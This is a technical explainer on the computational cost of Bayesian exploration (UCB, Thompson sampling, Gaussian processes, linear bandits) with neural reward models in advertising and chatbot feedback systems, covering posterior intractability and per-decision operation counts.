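# The decision-time cost of Bayesian uncertainty with neural reward models

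## Choosing actions with a learned reward model

Many computer systems repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. An advertising platform picks an ad for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. A company that trains a chatbot picks responses to send to raters and records which ones they prefer. Such systems often rely on a reward model, a function that predicts the reward of an action in a given context. Today this function is usually a neural network. The simplest approach is to take the action with the highest predicted reward. A Bayesian system also tracks how uncertain each prediction is and uses that uncertainty to decide which actions to try. It can then learn from fewer trials, but maintaining and using the uncertainty takes computation, some of which may happen at decision time, while a user waits. The method determines how much happens then and how much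 designers can move into training.

### The contextual bandit

*GuideBoot* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical advertising system. When a visitor opens a page, the system retrieves the ads eligible for that visitor, scores each with a reward model, shows the one with the top score and logs whether the visitor clicked. A separate process trains the model on the logged clicks and pushes the new version to the servers. In the paper's logs from two Tencent sites, each request came with 250 to 450 candidate ads at one site and 100 to 200 at the other. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, counted a median of 514 eligible ads per page view at Yahoo and a mean of 1,364, even after restricting the set of advertisers.

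Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe it as a series of rounds. In round $t$, the system observes $K$ actions, each with a vector $x_{t,a}$ of $d$ features that describe both the action and the context (the visitor, the page). It chooses one action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_{t,a_t}$. If the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the expected reward of an ad is its click-through rate. The system learns nothing directly about the other $K-1$ ads, because it cannot observe whether the visitor would have clicked on them.

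Regret measures how well a system does. It is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action every time. Over $T$ rounds, with $a_t^*$ the best action in round $t$,

$$R(T) = \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big].$$

Trying an ad that looks inferior usually adds to regret today, but it can reduce total regret because the system can use what it learns to make better choices later.

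In the chatbot version, the main difference is the feedback, which consists of choices between pairs of responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on such choices. They used a reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty to pick which pairs to have rated. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. A larger model trained on human feedback made the choices in place of human raters. Only part of the gain came from uncertainty, because the new system also updated its models as choices arrived, while the conventional one gathered all its data first.

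### Greedy choice and its blind spot

A greedy policy fits one set of parameters $\hat\theta$ to the past data and trusts it:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a f_{\hat\theta}(x_{t,a}),$$

where $f$ is the reward model. The trouble is that a greedy policy gathers data only about actions that already look good. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give a small case with three actions whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose the policy happens to try the worst one first and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that action is now well above the 0.5 it assumes for the untried ones. Further trials pull the estimate down towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the policy can go on choosing the worst action indefinitely.

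The usual fix that takes little computation is the epsilon-greedy policy, which takes the greedy action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a uniformly random action with probability $\epsilon$. It eventually tries every action, but it spends as many random trials on an action that a thousand failures have ruled out as on one it has hardly tried. With hundreds of candidate ads, most of the random trials go to ads that have no real chance of being the best.

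A better policy accounts for which predictions more data would change. Whether a visitor will click on an ad is uncertain for two reasons. Noise in the reward makes the next visitor's click unpredictable even if exactly half of all visitors are known to click. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the click rate itself, as when the ad has been shown only five times, and more data would reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore. If an ad's click rate is known to be one half, its outcomes are as noisy as possible, but showing it again gives no new information about that rate.

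More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data are informative about what is unknown. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a single hidden bit fixes the label in another region. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the hidden bit, but one observation from the second reveals it. A greedy system can have a similar problem. If a new ad shares no features with the leading ad, showing the leading ad a million more times doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the new one. The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and noise also depends on the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that a model that is too simple makes errors that no amount of data removes, and that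 researchers disagree about whether to count those errors as noise, given that a richer model would remove them.

### Bayes' rule, UCB and Thompson sampling

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of epistemic uncertainty. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the reward model and $D$ for the $n$ past observations, each a feature vector $x_i$ with its reward $r_i$. The system starts from a prior $P(\theta)$, which states how plausible each setting of the parameters is before any data. It multiplies that plausibility by the probability that the setting gives to each reward observed, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

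$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The result is the posterior. It is a distribution over whole models, and through them over the expected reward of every action.

There are two common ways to act on it. An upper confidence bound (UCB) policy adds a bonus to each prediction and takes the highest total:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\hat\mu_t(a) + c_t(a)\big],$$

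where $\hat\mu_t(a)$ is the estimated expected reward and $c_t(a)$ a margin wide enough that the true value lies within it with high probability. Not every UCB method is Bayesian, since one can also derive the margin from the statistics of repeated sampling. The Bayesian reading is that the total is a high quantile of the posterior, which is how Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, build their policies. For a bandit without context, Li and colleagues note, a well-chosen margin keeps regret growing only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the best rate possible.

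Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, draws one model from the posterior and acts greedily on it:

$$\theta' \sim P(\theta \mid D), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a f_{\theta'}(x_{t,a}).$$

The probability of choosing each action then equals the posterior probability that it is the best. The draw is a plausible success rate, though Russo and colleagues warn that it is commonly mistaken for a plausible outcome, such as a click.

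### One decision, three policies

Suppose the choice is between an old ad with 600 clicks from 1,000 impressions and a new ad with two clicks from five. These counts come from an example by Russo and colleagues and keep the arithmetic short, though real click rates are far lower. If the prior treats every click rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the posterior for each ad's click rate a beta distribution, which is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1. Its two parameters are one plus the number of clicks and one plus the number of impressions without a click.

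| | Old ad | New ad | Policy and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | Beta(601, 401) | Beta(3, 4) | |
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.429 | Greedy: old ad |
| Standard deviation | 0.015 | 0.175 | |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.631 | 0.778 | UCB: new ad |
| Probability of the higher draw | 0.82 | 0.18 | Thompson: new ad about one time in five |

The greedy policy will very likely never show the new ad again. UCB shows it immediately but stops if enough visitors do not click. With the bonus fixed at two standard deviations, three visitors in a row who do not click lower the new ad's total to 0.576, and UCB returns to the old ad. The size of the bonus matters, because at one standard deviation the totals are 0.615 for the old ad and 0.604 for the new one, and UCB makes the same choice as the greedy policy. Thompson sampling needs no such setting once the prior is fixed. An epsilon-greedy policy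 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would show the new ad 5 percent of the time, even after it had proved worse over 5,000 impressions.

UCB and Thompson sampling also differ in how they handle late feedback, which is normal in practice because systems update their models in batches. Between updates, UCB always chooses the same action for the same input, whereas Thompson sampling varies its choices. Chapelle and Li simulated a pool of ten items over a million rounds. UCB's regret was 2.65 times that of Thompson sampling when feedback arrived after every round, and 3.82 times when it arrived every 1,000 rounds.

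On advertising data, policies that used the posterior had roughly a sixth to a quarter less regret than the purely greedy policy. Chapelle and Li took real page views and ads, simulated the clicks, and updated a logistic regression model once an hour. At its best setting, Thompson sampling had a regret in click-through rate of 3.72 percent, and LinUCB, a UCB method for linear models, had 4.14 percent. Epsilon-greedy's random exploration gained almost nothing, with a regret of 4.98 percent against 5.00 for the greedy policy. Choosing ads at random gave 31.95 percent.

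### What a decision costs

The word "inference" has two meanings in this subject. To a statistician it means drawing conclusions from data, which for a Bayesian means computing the posterior. To an engineer it means running a trained model; Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it that way and adds that statisticians mean something different. Pan and colleagues use both senses within a few sentences, first when they call exact probabilistic inference intractable and then when they object to the inference time of approximate methods. The difference matters because a method might take hours to compute a posterior overnight and then choose each ad in a millisecond. The terms "computing the posterior" and "decision time" avoid the confusion.

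We describe the cost of each method with four quantities. The first three measure decision-time cost, and the last measures training cost. The baseline is a greedy policy with one neural network of $p$ weights.

| Entry | What it counts | Greedy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Arithmetic needed to choose one action | $K$ forward passes |
| Delay | Time from request to choice | About one forward pass if all $K$ run in parallel |
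| Memory | Numbers the system must hold ready to decide | $p$ weights |
| Training cost | Work on the models between decisions | Updates to one network |

A forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one input. The network in Pan and colleagues' advertising experiments turns each of 25 input fields into eight numbers and feeds the resulting 200 numbers through two hidden layers of 128 units. This takes about 42,000 multiplications per ad, or 19 million for a request with 450 candidates. Asghari and colleagues' reward models are each built on a language model with about nine billion weights, and their online method samples sixteen responses to every prompt. An extra forward pass per candidate therefore takes far more computation with these models than with the advertising network.

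More computation does not always add much delay. Ten networks running in parallel on ten machines do ten times the computation of one and hold ten times the weights, but they may answer almost as quickly. If ten passes must run one after another, the delay multiplies too. Advertising has explicit limits on delay. When Google auctions an ad space, it sends a request to outside bidders, and the deadline for a reply is typically between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, including network time, according to Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering*. Google requires 85 percent of replies to arrive in time and sends fewer requests to bidders who don't consistently meet this requirement.

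Limits on computation are looser during training than when choosing an action, because no visitor is waiting. But a system that updates its model every ten seconds must still finish each update in about that time, and a company that trains five networks instead of one needs enough machines to train them.

### The case for moving uncertainty into training

Pan and colleagues give a compact argument about where the cost of uncertainty should fall. It has three steps.

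1. Exact posteriors are out of reach for complex reward models. Bayesian regression supplies a posterior for linear models and for close relatives such as logistic regression, but no comparable calculation is feasible when a deep network predicts the reward.
2. Even with the posterior in hand, deciding takes much more computation than acting greedily. By their count, UCB methods for linear models need time that grows with $d^2$, and Thompson sampling for linear models needs time that grows with $d^3$. They add that Gaussian processes, a non-linear Bayesian method, require still more, and that Bayesian neural networks which rely on random sampling also slow each decision considerably.
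3. Real systems cannot accept the delay. In their words, "Such slowdown in decision-making is often unacceptable in real applications."

The GuideBoot paper concludes that uncertainty should be estimated during training. Its method trains several networks, each on a differently altered version of the data, with more alteration where the system has less experience. At decision time it picks one network at random and chooses the ad that network scores highest, so choosing among $K$ ads requires $K$ forward passes, the same number as a greedy policy.

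## Why a deep network has no computable exact posterior

A model's exact posterior can be computed only if a particular integral can be worked out. The argument for moving uncertainty into training starts from the claim that exact posteriors can't be computed for complex reward models, but complexity doesn't reliably predict which models have this problem. A Gaussian process can fit very complicated functions and still have an exact posterior, while logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics, has no usable formula for its posterior.

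### Linear regression

In a linear reward model, the expected reward of an action with features $x$ is $x^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ holds $d$ weights. Suppose each observed reward equals this value plus Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum:

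$$\log P(\theta \mid D) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\theta^\top\theta + \text{constant}.$$

Every term is at most quadratic in the weights. Let $X$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the feature vectors and $r$ the vector of rewards. Completing the square gives

$$\log P(\theta \mid D) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - m)^\top A\,(\theta - m) + \text{constant},$$

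$$A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I, \qquad m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}A^{-1}X^\top r.$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean $m$ and covariance $A^{-1}$. A standard formula gives the constant that makes the total probability one, so the system does not have to compute an integral. The posterior for a candidate's expected reward is also Gaussian, with mean $x^\top m$ and variance $x^\top A^{-1}x$.

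With one weight and both variances equal to 1, three observations with feature 1 and rewards 1, 2 and 3 give $A = 4$ and $m = 1.5$. The weight then has variance 0.25. A candidate with feature 2 has an expected reward with mean 3 and variance 1.

The posterior stays Gaussian however much data arrives because the predictions are linear in the weights and both the noise and the prior are Gaussian. The log likelihood and the log prior are then both quadratic in the weights, and so is their sum. The features can be any function of the raw inputs, including nonlinear ones, as long as the predictions remain linear in the weights.

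### Clicks and logistic regression

The old and new ads compared earlier had exact beta posteriors, even though clicks are not Gaussian, because each ad had its own click rate. The difficulty begins when many ads share weights. Logistic regression passes $x^\top\theta$ through an S-shaped curve to get a click probability of $1/(1+e^{-x^\top\theta})$. Each click then adds $-\log(1+e^{-x^\top\theta})$ to the log posterior. This term is not quadratic, and $n$ such terms do not combine into a single term of the same kind. *The data augmentation algorithm* (2024), a review of sampling methods, calls the resulting density intractable.

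Bayesian logistic regression therefore supplies the posterior that Pan and colleagues assume only if an approximate or sampled posterior counts. Sampling works well. *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Pólya-Gamma latent variables* (Polson, Scott and Windle, 2012) adds one auxiliary random variable for each observation, designed so that the weights have a Gaussian posterior once the auxiliary variables are fixed. The computer alternates between drawing the auxiliary variables given the weights and the weights given the auxiliary variables. The longer it runs, the closer the distribution of its draws comes to the true posterior, although it never produces a formula for that posterior.

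Probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, does have a formula for its posterior. It replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian, and so also loses the quadratic form, as *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) explains. Durante nevertheless proved in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (2018) that the posterior belongs to a known family of skewed distributions. The posterior's normalising constant is the probability that $n$ correlated Gaussian variables all fall below given limits. This probability gets harder to compute as $n$ grows, and Durante puts the practical range at a few hundred observations, far fewer than an advertising system logs.

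### The integral over a network's weights

For a neural network with $p$ weights, Bayes' rule takes the same form as before. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, write out the normalising constant that the proportional form of the rule leaves implicit:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{i} P(r_i \mid x_i, \theta)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(D) = \int_{\mathbb{R}^p} P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i \mid x_i, \theta)\,d\theta.$$

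The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, because it takes one forward pass per observation. The denominator adds up the numerator over every possible setting.

The Gaussian formula fails even for a network with one input, one hidden unit and no nonlinear activation function, which predicts $w_1 w_2 x$. The squared error $(r - w_1 w_2 x)^2$ contains $w_1^2 w_2^2 x^2$, which is fourth order in the weights, so the posterior is not Gaussian even though the noise and the prior are. Deep networks nest many such products inside nonlinear functions. Fixing $w_1$ makes the error quadratic in $w_2$, which is why methods that keep uncertainty only in the last layer can use the formula for linear models.

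With two weights, the lack of a formula hardly matters, because a computer can evaluate the numerator on a fine grid and add up the results. This becomes infeasible as the number of weights grows. Ten values for each of 100 weights give $10^{100}$ points, and a machine that evaluated $10^{18}$ points a second would need $10^{82}$ seconds. The advertising network described earlier has about 42,000 weights in its layers, so the same grid would have about $10^{42{,}000}$ points.

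Random draws can do better than a grid, at least on very small datasets. Hron and colleagues used rejection sampling, drawing weights from the prior and keeping each draw with a probability given by how well it fitted the data. The kept draws are exact samples from the posterior. They kept 3,187 of two million draws for a network with three hidden layers of one unit each, and 8,596 for one with three layers of 1,000 units. The larger network has about two million weights, so a high dimension does not by itself prevent exact sampling. But the acceptance rate depends on how often a random network fits all the data, and it falls quickly as data accumulates. If each further observation halved the rate, another 100 observations would cut it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

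### Intractable, expensive and approximable

For a deep network's posterior, "intractable" means that nobody has a formula for the integral or a feasible procedure that computes it exactly on a realistic dataset. The probit posterior, by contrast, has an exact formula, but the computation needed to use it grows until it is no longer worthwhile. An intractable posterior may well be approximable, meaning that some feasible procedure comes close enough for the decision at hand.

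Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue for sampling in neural networks. They accept that $P(D)$ is intractable in large networks, but Markov chain samplers do not need it. These samplers compare two settings of the weights, and $P(D)$ cancels from the ratio of their posterior probabilities. They report that once ordinary training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling now takes about as long as that training did. Older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. Most of the networks in this work have millions of weights, not billions. The samples are also approximate, since Sommer and Rügamer advise against strictly applying the correction for the sampler's step-size error, which rejects nearly every move in high dimensions.

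The first step of Pan and colleagues' argument is therefore correct for deep networks, but it rules out only the exact posterior. Approximate posteriors are still available, so the case for handling uncertainty in training has to rest on how much computation they require when the system makes a decision.

### Many copies of the same network

Researchers often attribute the difficulty to symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of $h$ units has $h!$ such orderings. With tanh activations, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the count by $2^h$. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer et al., 2023) puts the number of equivalent settings for a single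 layer of 128 tanh units at $1.31 \times 10^{254}$.

Each peak (or mode) of the posterior therefore appears many times. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) shows this with a network of two hidden units. In a plot of the output weights from 10,000 trained copies, the main peak appears twice, as mirror images. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero, have a further symmetry. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so equivalent settings form continuous curves. A Gaussian prior favours the points on such a curve where the incoming and outgoing weights have similar sizes.

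The copies all give the same output, and under a standard Gaussian prior the reordered and sign-flipped copies are equally probable. Averaging predictions over one copy of the posterior therefore gives the same result as averaging over all of them, as Wiese and colleagues prove for finitely many copies. They tested a network with three layers of 16 tanh units, which has $2.58 \times 10^{54}$ equivalent versions of almost every parameter setting. Its predictions had stabilized by 1,274 samples.

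Removing the symmetry would hardly make the integral easier to compute. If the advertising network used tanh in its two layers of 128 units, symmetry would account for a factor of about $10^{508}$, and dividing the $10^{42{,}000}$ grid points by that factor leaves about $10^{41{,}500}$. Distinct peaks can also remain. When Wiese and colleagues removed the symmetries from the posterior of a three-unit network, they found three peaks on one dataset. Each corresponded to a different explanation of the data, so an approximation built around one peak would have missed the other two.

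Symmetry does harm some approximations of the posterior. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that a single-peaked distribution fitted to the posterior can end up centred between two equivalent peaks. For example, if we average the weights of a two-unit network with those of a copy whose units are swapped, both units get the same weights, and the network computes a different and usually worse function.

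Larger networks have more copies, yet their posteriors look less fragmented. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a linear network with one input, $h$ hidden units and one output. Suppose the data fix the slope of the network's predictions at $\beta$. The covariance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is then $\beta/h$. With 1,000 hidden units, the variance of each weight is still close to its prior variance, even though the function is known.

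### Predicting rewards instead of weights

The posterior over weights is arguably the wrong target, because a system that chooses among $K$ ads has no direct use for the weights. Thompson sampling needs one joint draw of the $K$ expected rewards, and UCB needs a high quantile for each. For a request with 450 candidates, the system needs a distribution over 450 expected rewards instead of 42,000 weights, and symmetric copies of the weights no longer count separately because they give the same rewards.

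However, the distribution must be joint. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters of a coin. One is certain that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time. The other believes there is a two-thirds chance that it always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds, but the first gives ten tails in a row a chance of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it a chance of 1 in 3. Only the second forecaster has epistemic uncertainty, and a prediction of one toss cannot show it.

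The same thing happens in a bandit with $K$ actions where all but one give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the remaining action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, also with equal probability. Every action has a predicted reward of one half. A policy that uses joint predictions tries the unusual action first and learns in one round which kind it is, while a policy that uses only single-outcome predictions cannot distinguish the actions and needs a number of rounds proportional to $K$ to find the best one. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared deep learning methods on synthetic problems and found clear differences between them once it evaluated joint predictions of ten outcomes.

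Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough. Their version of Thompson sampling, for actions with rewards of 0 or 1, imagines $\tau$ future outcomes of every action and chooses on the basis of those. If the imagined outcomes differ from those of the exact posterior by at most $\epsilon$ on average, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions), then the average regret per round satisfies

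$$\frac{R(T)}{T} \le \sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{2T}} + \sqrt{2\epsilon} + \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}.$$

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling, and it shrinks over the rounds. The rest comes from the approximation and stays constant. This worst-case guarantee is demanding. With ten actions, keeping $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ down to 0.01 requires half a million imagined outcomes per action.

Changing the target does not remove the main difficulty. For a neural network, the joint distribution of rewards is still an average over the posterior of the weights, and Wen and colleagues treat its exact computation as intractable in the problems of interest. The candidates also change with every request, so the system must be able to produce the joint distribution for any set of inputs. It must also revise that distribution as rewards arrive. In a related result for pure prediction, Wen and colleagues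 prove that a system that updates its parameters one observation at a time must retain almost all the information in the data about future outcomes taken together, even if it is evaluated only on how well it predicts the next one.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process avoids the integral over weights by placing the prior directly on functions. Under this prior, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and is usually large when the inputs are similar. If the noise is also Gaussian, the past rewards and the unknown value at a new input are jointly Gaussian, and the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another gives the exact posterior:

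$$\mu(x) = c(x)^\top C^{-1} r, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - c(x)^\top C^{-1} c(x).$$

Here $C$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances between past inputs, with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ added along the diagonal. The vector $c(x)$ holds the $n$ covariances between the candidate $x$ and the past inputs. The prior mean is zero.

The operation counts follow from these formulas. To fit the model, the system factors $C$ into $LL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. It can then compute $\alpha = C^{-1}r$ once and store it. The mean for a candidate is $c(x)^\top\alpha$, a sum of $n$ products. The system cannot reuse a stored vector for the variance, because $c(x)$ appears on both sides of $C^{-1}$. It must solve $Lu = c(x)$ for each candidate, which takes on the order of $n^2$ operations, and then compute $k(x,x) - u^\top u$. The table gives the orders of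 magnitude for 10,000 observations and 450 candidates, counting each kernel evaluation as one operation.

| Step | Operations | With $n = 10{,}000$, $K = 450$ | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor the matrix | $n^3$ | 1 trillion | At each refit |
| Means of all candidates | $Kn$ | 4.5 million | At each decision |
| Variances of all candidates | $Kn^2$ | 45 billion | At each decision |

The advertising network needs 19 million multiplications for the same request, so the variances alone take over a thousand times as much computation. The memory needed to store the factor also grows with $n^2$, and a million observations would take several terabytes. Thompson sampling also needs the covariances between candidates, which take about $K^2n + K^3$ more operations to compute.

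Bayesian linear regression is the special case with the kernel $\sigma_0^2\,x^\top x'$. Its work per candidate depends on the number of features rather than the amount of data, because the $d \times d$ matrix $A$ carries the same information as the $n \times n$ matrix $C$. A general kernel has no such small matrix. Gaussian processes therefore have an exact posterior, but deciding with it is still slow, which supports the second step of Pan and colleagues' argument.

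The formulas also depend on Gaussian noise. When the data are clicks or raters' choices between two chatbot responses, the likelihood again contains the S-shaped curve, so the posterior over functions is no longer Gaussian.

### Infinitely wide networks

Some neural networks become Gaussian processes as their hidden layers widen. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the original argument, which Radford Neal published in 1996. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of $h$ terms, one per hidden unit. Before any data is seen, these terms are random and independent. If the activation function is bounded and the output weights have variance proportional to $1/h$, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as $h$ grows. The outputs at several inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the network's prior over functions becomes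 a Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to networks with many layers, and later work covers convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks, according to *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020).

Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior converges too, provided that the probability of the data is a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs. So with Gaussian noise, a computer can calculate the exact posterior of a network with infinitely many weights, using the amount of computation given above for a Gaussian process, but it can't do this for an ordinary finite network. They also drew exact posterior samples for small datasets, and the mean and covariance of the network's predictions converged to those of the Gaussian process as the layers grew from one unit to 1,000.

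These results describe real reward models only approximately, because they hold in the limit of infinite width and real networks have finite width. The 2018 paper found close agreement between finite Bayesian networks and Gaussian processes in several cases, but not as a general rule. The limit also depends on the architecture. If one layer stays narrow while the others grow, the network converges to a composition of Gaussian processes, which lacks the simple closed form.

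Ordinary training also produces a different distribution than Bayes' rule does. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, consider infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train by gradient descent until they fit the data. These networks' predictions follow a Gaussian process, but its covariance does not have the form of a Bayesian posterior. So even at infinite width, the spread among trained networks does not match the exact posterior unless the training procedure changes.

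In the limits described here, the hidden layers also do not adapt to the task, because the architecture and the prior fix the kernel before any data arrives. Zanger and colleagues point out that outputs sharing hidden layers become statistically independent in this regime, because training one output no longer changes features that the others use. The infinite-width posterior is therefore exact for a model that does not learn features. Finite networks do learn them, which is much of the reason to prefer a deep reward model to a fixed kernel.

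## What LinUCB, GLM-UCB and linear Thompson sampling cost per decision

The posterior of a linear model consists of the mean vector $m$ and the $d \times d$ matrix $A$, so choosing an action takes the same work after a million observations as after a hundred, unlike with a Gaussian process. Pan and colleagues nevertheless count such decisions as slow, with time of order $d^2$ for UCB and $d^3$ for Thompson sampling. The $d^2$ figure is right in most applications, but the $d^3$ figure applies only if the system repeats a calculation whose result it could store. If it stores the result, Thompson sampling can be almost as fast as a greedy policy.

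### The LinUCB score

A greedy linear policy multiplies each of a candidate's $d$ features by a weight and adds up the results. This takes $d$ multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per candidate, or $Kd$ per request. LinUCB, which Li and colleagues introduced for recommending news articles, adds a bonus:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big[x_{t,a}^\top m + \alpha\sqrt{x_{t,a}^\top A^{-1}x_{t,a}}\,\Big].$$

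The square root is the posterior standard deviation of the candidate's expected reward, and $\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations to add. For a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Li and colleagues use $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which is about 2.36 for a probability of 95 percent. They warn that this value may be larger than necessary and that tuning it can bring in more clicks.

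For each candidate $x$, computing the predicted reward $x^\top m$ takes $d$ multiply-adds. If the system already stores $A^{-1}$, computing $x^\top A^{-1}x$ for the bonus takes $d^2$ for the product $A^{-1}x$ and another $d$ to multiply the result by $x$. The total is $d^2 + 2d$ per candidate, nearly all of it for the bonus. Storing a triangular factor of $A$ instead of the inverse halves the $d^2$ term, but the total still grows quadratically with $d$.

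Li and colleagues dealt with this by keeping $d$ very small. They started with 1,193 features for each user and 83 for each article, and condensed the user features to six. Computing a variance with six features takes 42 multiply-adds, while using all 1,193 would take about 1.4 million. They said that storing and retrieving large amounts of information about users and articles is impractical for an online service. LinUCB still got 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context.

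In the simpler of the two models, every article has its own weights and matrix. The arithmetic per candidate stays the same, but the system must hold $K$ matrices. The other model adds weights that all articles share.

### Updating the inverse

Inverting a $d \times d$ matrix from scratch takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, but a new observation changes $A$ in a very simple way. With a noise variance of 1, choosing an action with features $x_t$ adds $x_tx_t^\top$ to $A$. This is a rank-one change, meaning that a single vector determines it, and the new inverse follows from the old one by the Sherman–Morrison formula:

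$$(A + x_tx_t^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{vv^\top}{1 + x_t^\top v}, \qquad v = A^{-1}x_t.$$

In the earlier example with one weight, $A$ was 4 and the variance was 0.25. One more observation with feature 1 raises $A$ to 5. The formula gives $v = 0.25$, and the variance falls to $0.25 - 0.0625/1.25 = 0.2$, the inverse of 5. In $d$ dimensions, the formula takes $d^2$ multiply-adds for $v$ and at most $d^2$ more for the correction. *Efficient Linear Bandits through Matrix Sketching* gives this as the reason linear UCB and linear Thompson sampling avoid cubic time when they update.

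The update happens after the choice, so it counts as training computation. Li and colleagues suggest reducing computation further by adding each observation to $A$ immediately but recomputing the inverse only periodically.

If the actions' features never change, the same formula can also remove the $d^2$ per candidate from the decision. *Parametric Bandits* (Filippi, Cappé and colleagues) shows that after an observation the variance $x^\top A^{-1}x$ of any other action falls by $(x^\top v)^2/(1 + x_t^\top v)$. The system can then use $v$ to correct every stored variance with one inner product per action. All $K$ corrections take $d^2 + Kd$ multiply-adds, and the system can make them between decisions. At decision time, it only has to compute the greedy scores and add a stored bonus to each. So UCB needs $d^2$ per candidate only when the features change from one request to the next, as in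 advertising, where $x$ describes the visitor as well as the ad.

### GLM-UCB and refitting

Filippi and colleagues designed their algorithm, GLM-UCB, for generalized linear models. In these models the expected reward is $\mu(x^\top\theta)$, where the link function $\mu$ is an increasing curve. (Statisticians call $\mu$ the inverse link.) The S-shaped logistic curve suits clicks, and the exponential function suits counts. The policy is

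$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big[\mu(x_a^\top\hat\theta) + \rho_t\sqrt{x_a^\top M^{-1}x_a}\,\Big],$$

where $M$ is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the actions chosen so far and $\rho_t$ grows slowly with time. Pan and colleagues describe GLM-UCB as an application of Bayesian logistic regression. In fact it has no posterior. The estimate $\hat\theta$ comes from maximum likelihood, and the bonus comes from a confidence bound. But $M$ does the job that $A$ does in LinUCB, so the bonus again takes about $d^2$ multiply-adds per candidate. Evaluating the link function adds very little.

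Later versions put the bonus inside the link function. Because $\mu$ is increasing, the action with the highest $x^\top\theta$ also has the highest expected reward, so the UCB-GLM algorithm in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2017) ranks actions by $x^\top\hat\theta$ plus a bonus, without evaluating $\mu$. The two versions can choose different actions because a bonus inside the link function has less effect on the predicted click rate where the logistic curve is flat, as it is for rarely clicked ads. Both need practically the same amount of computation per decision.

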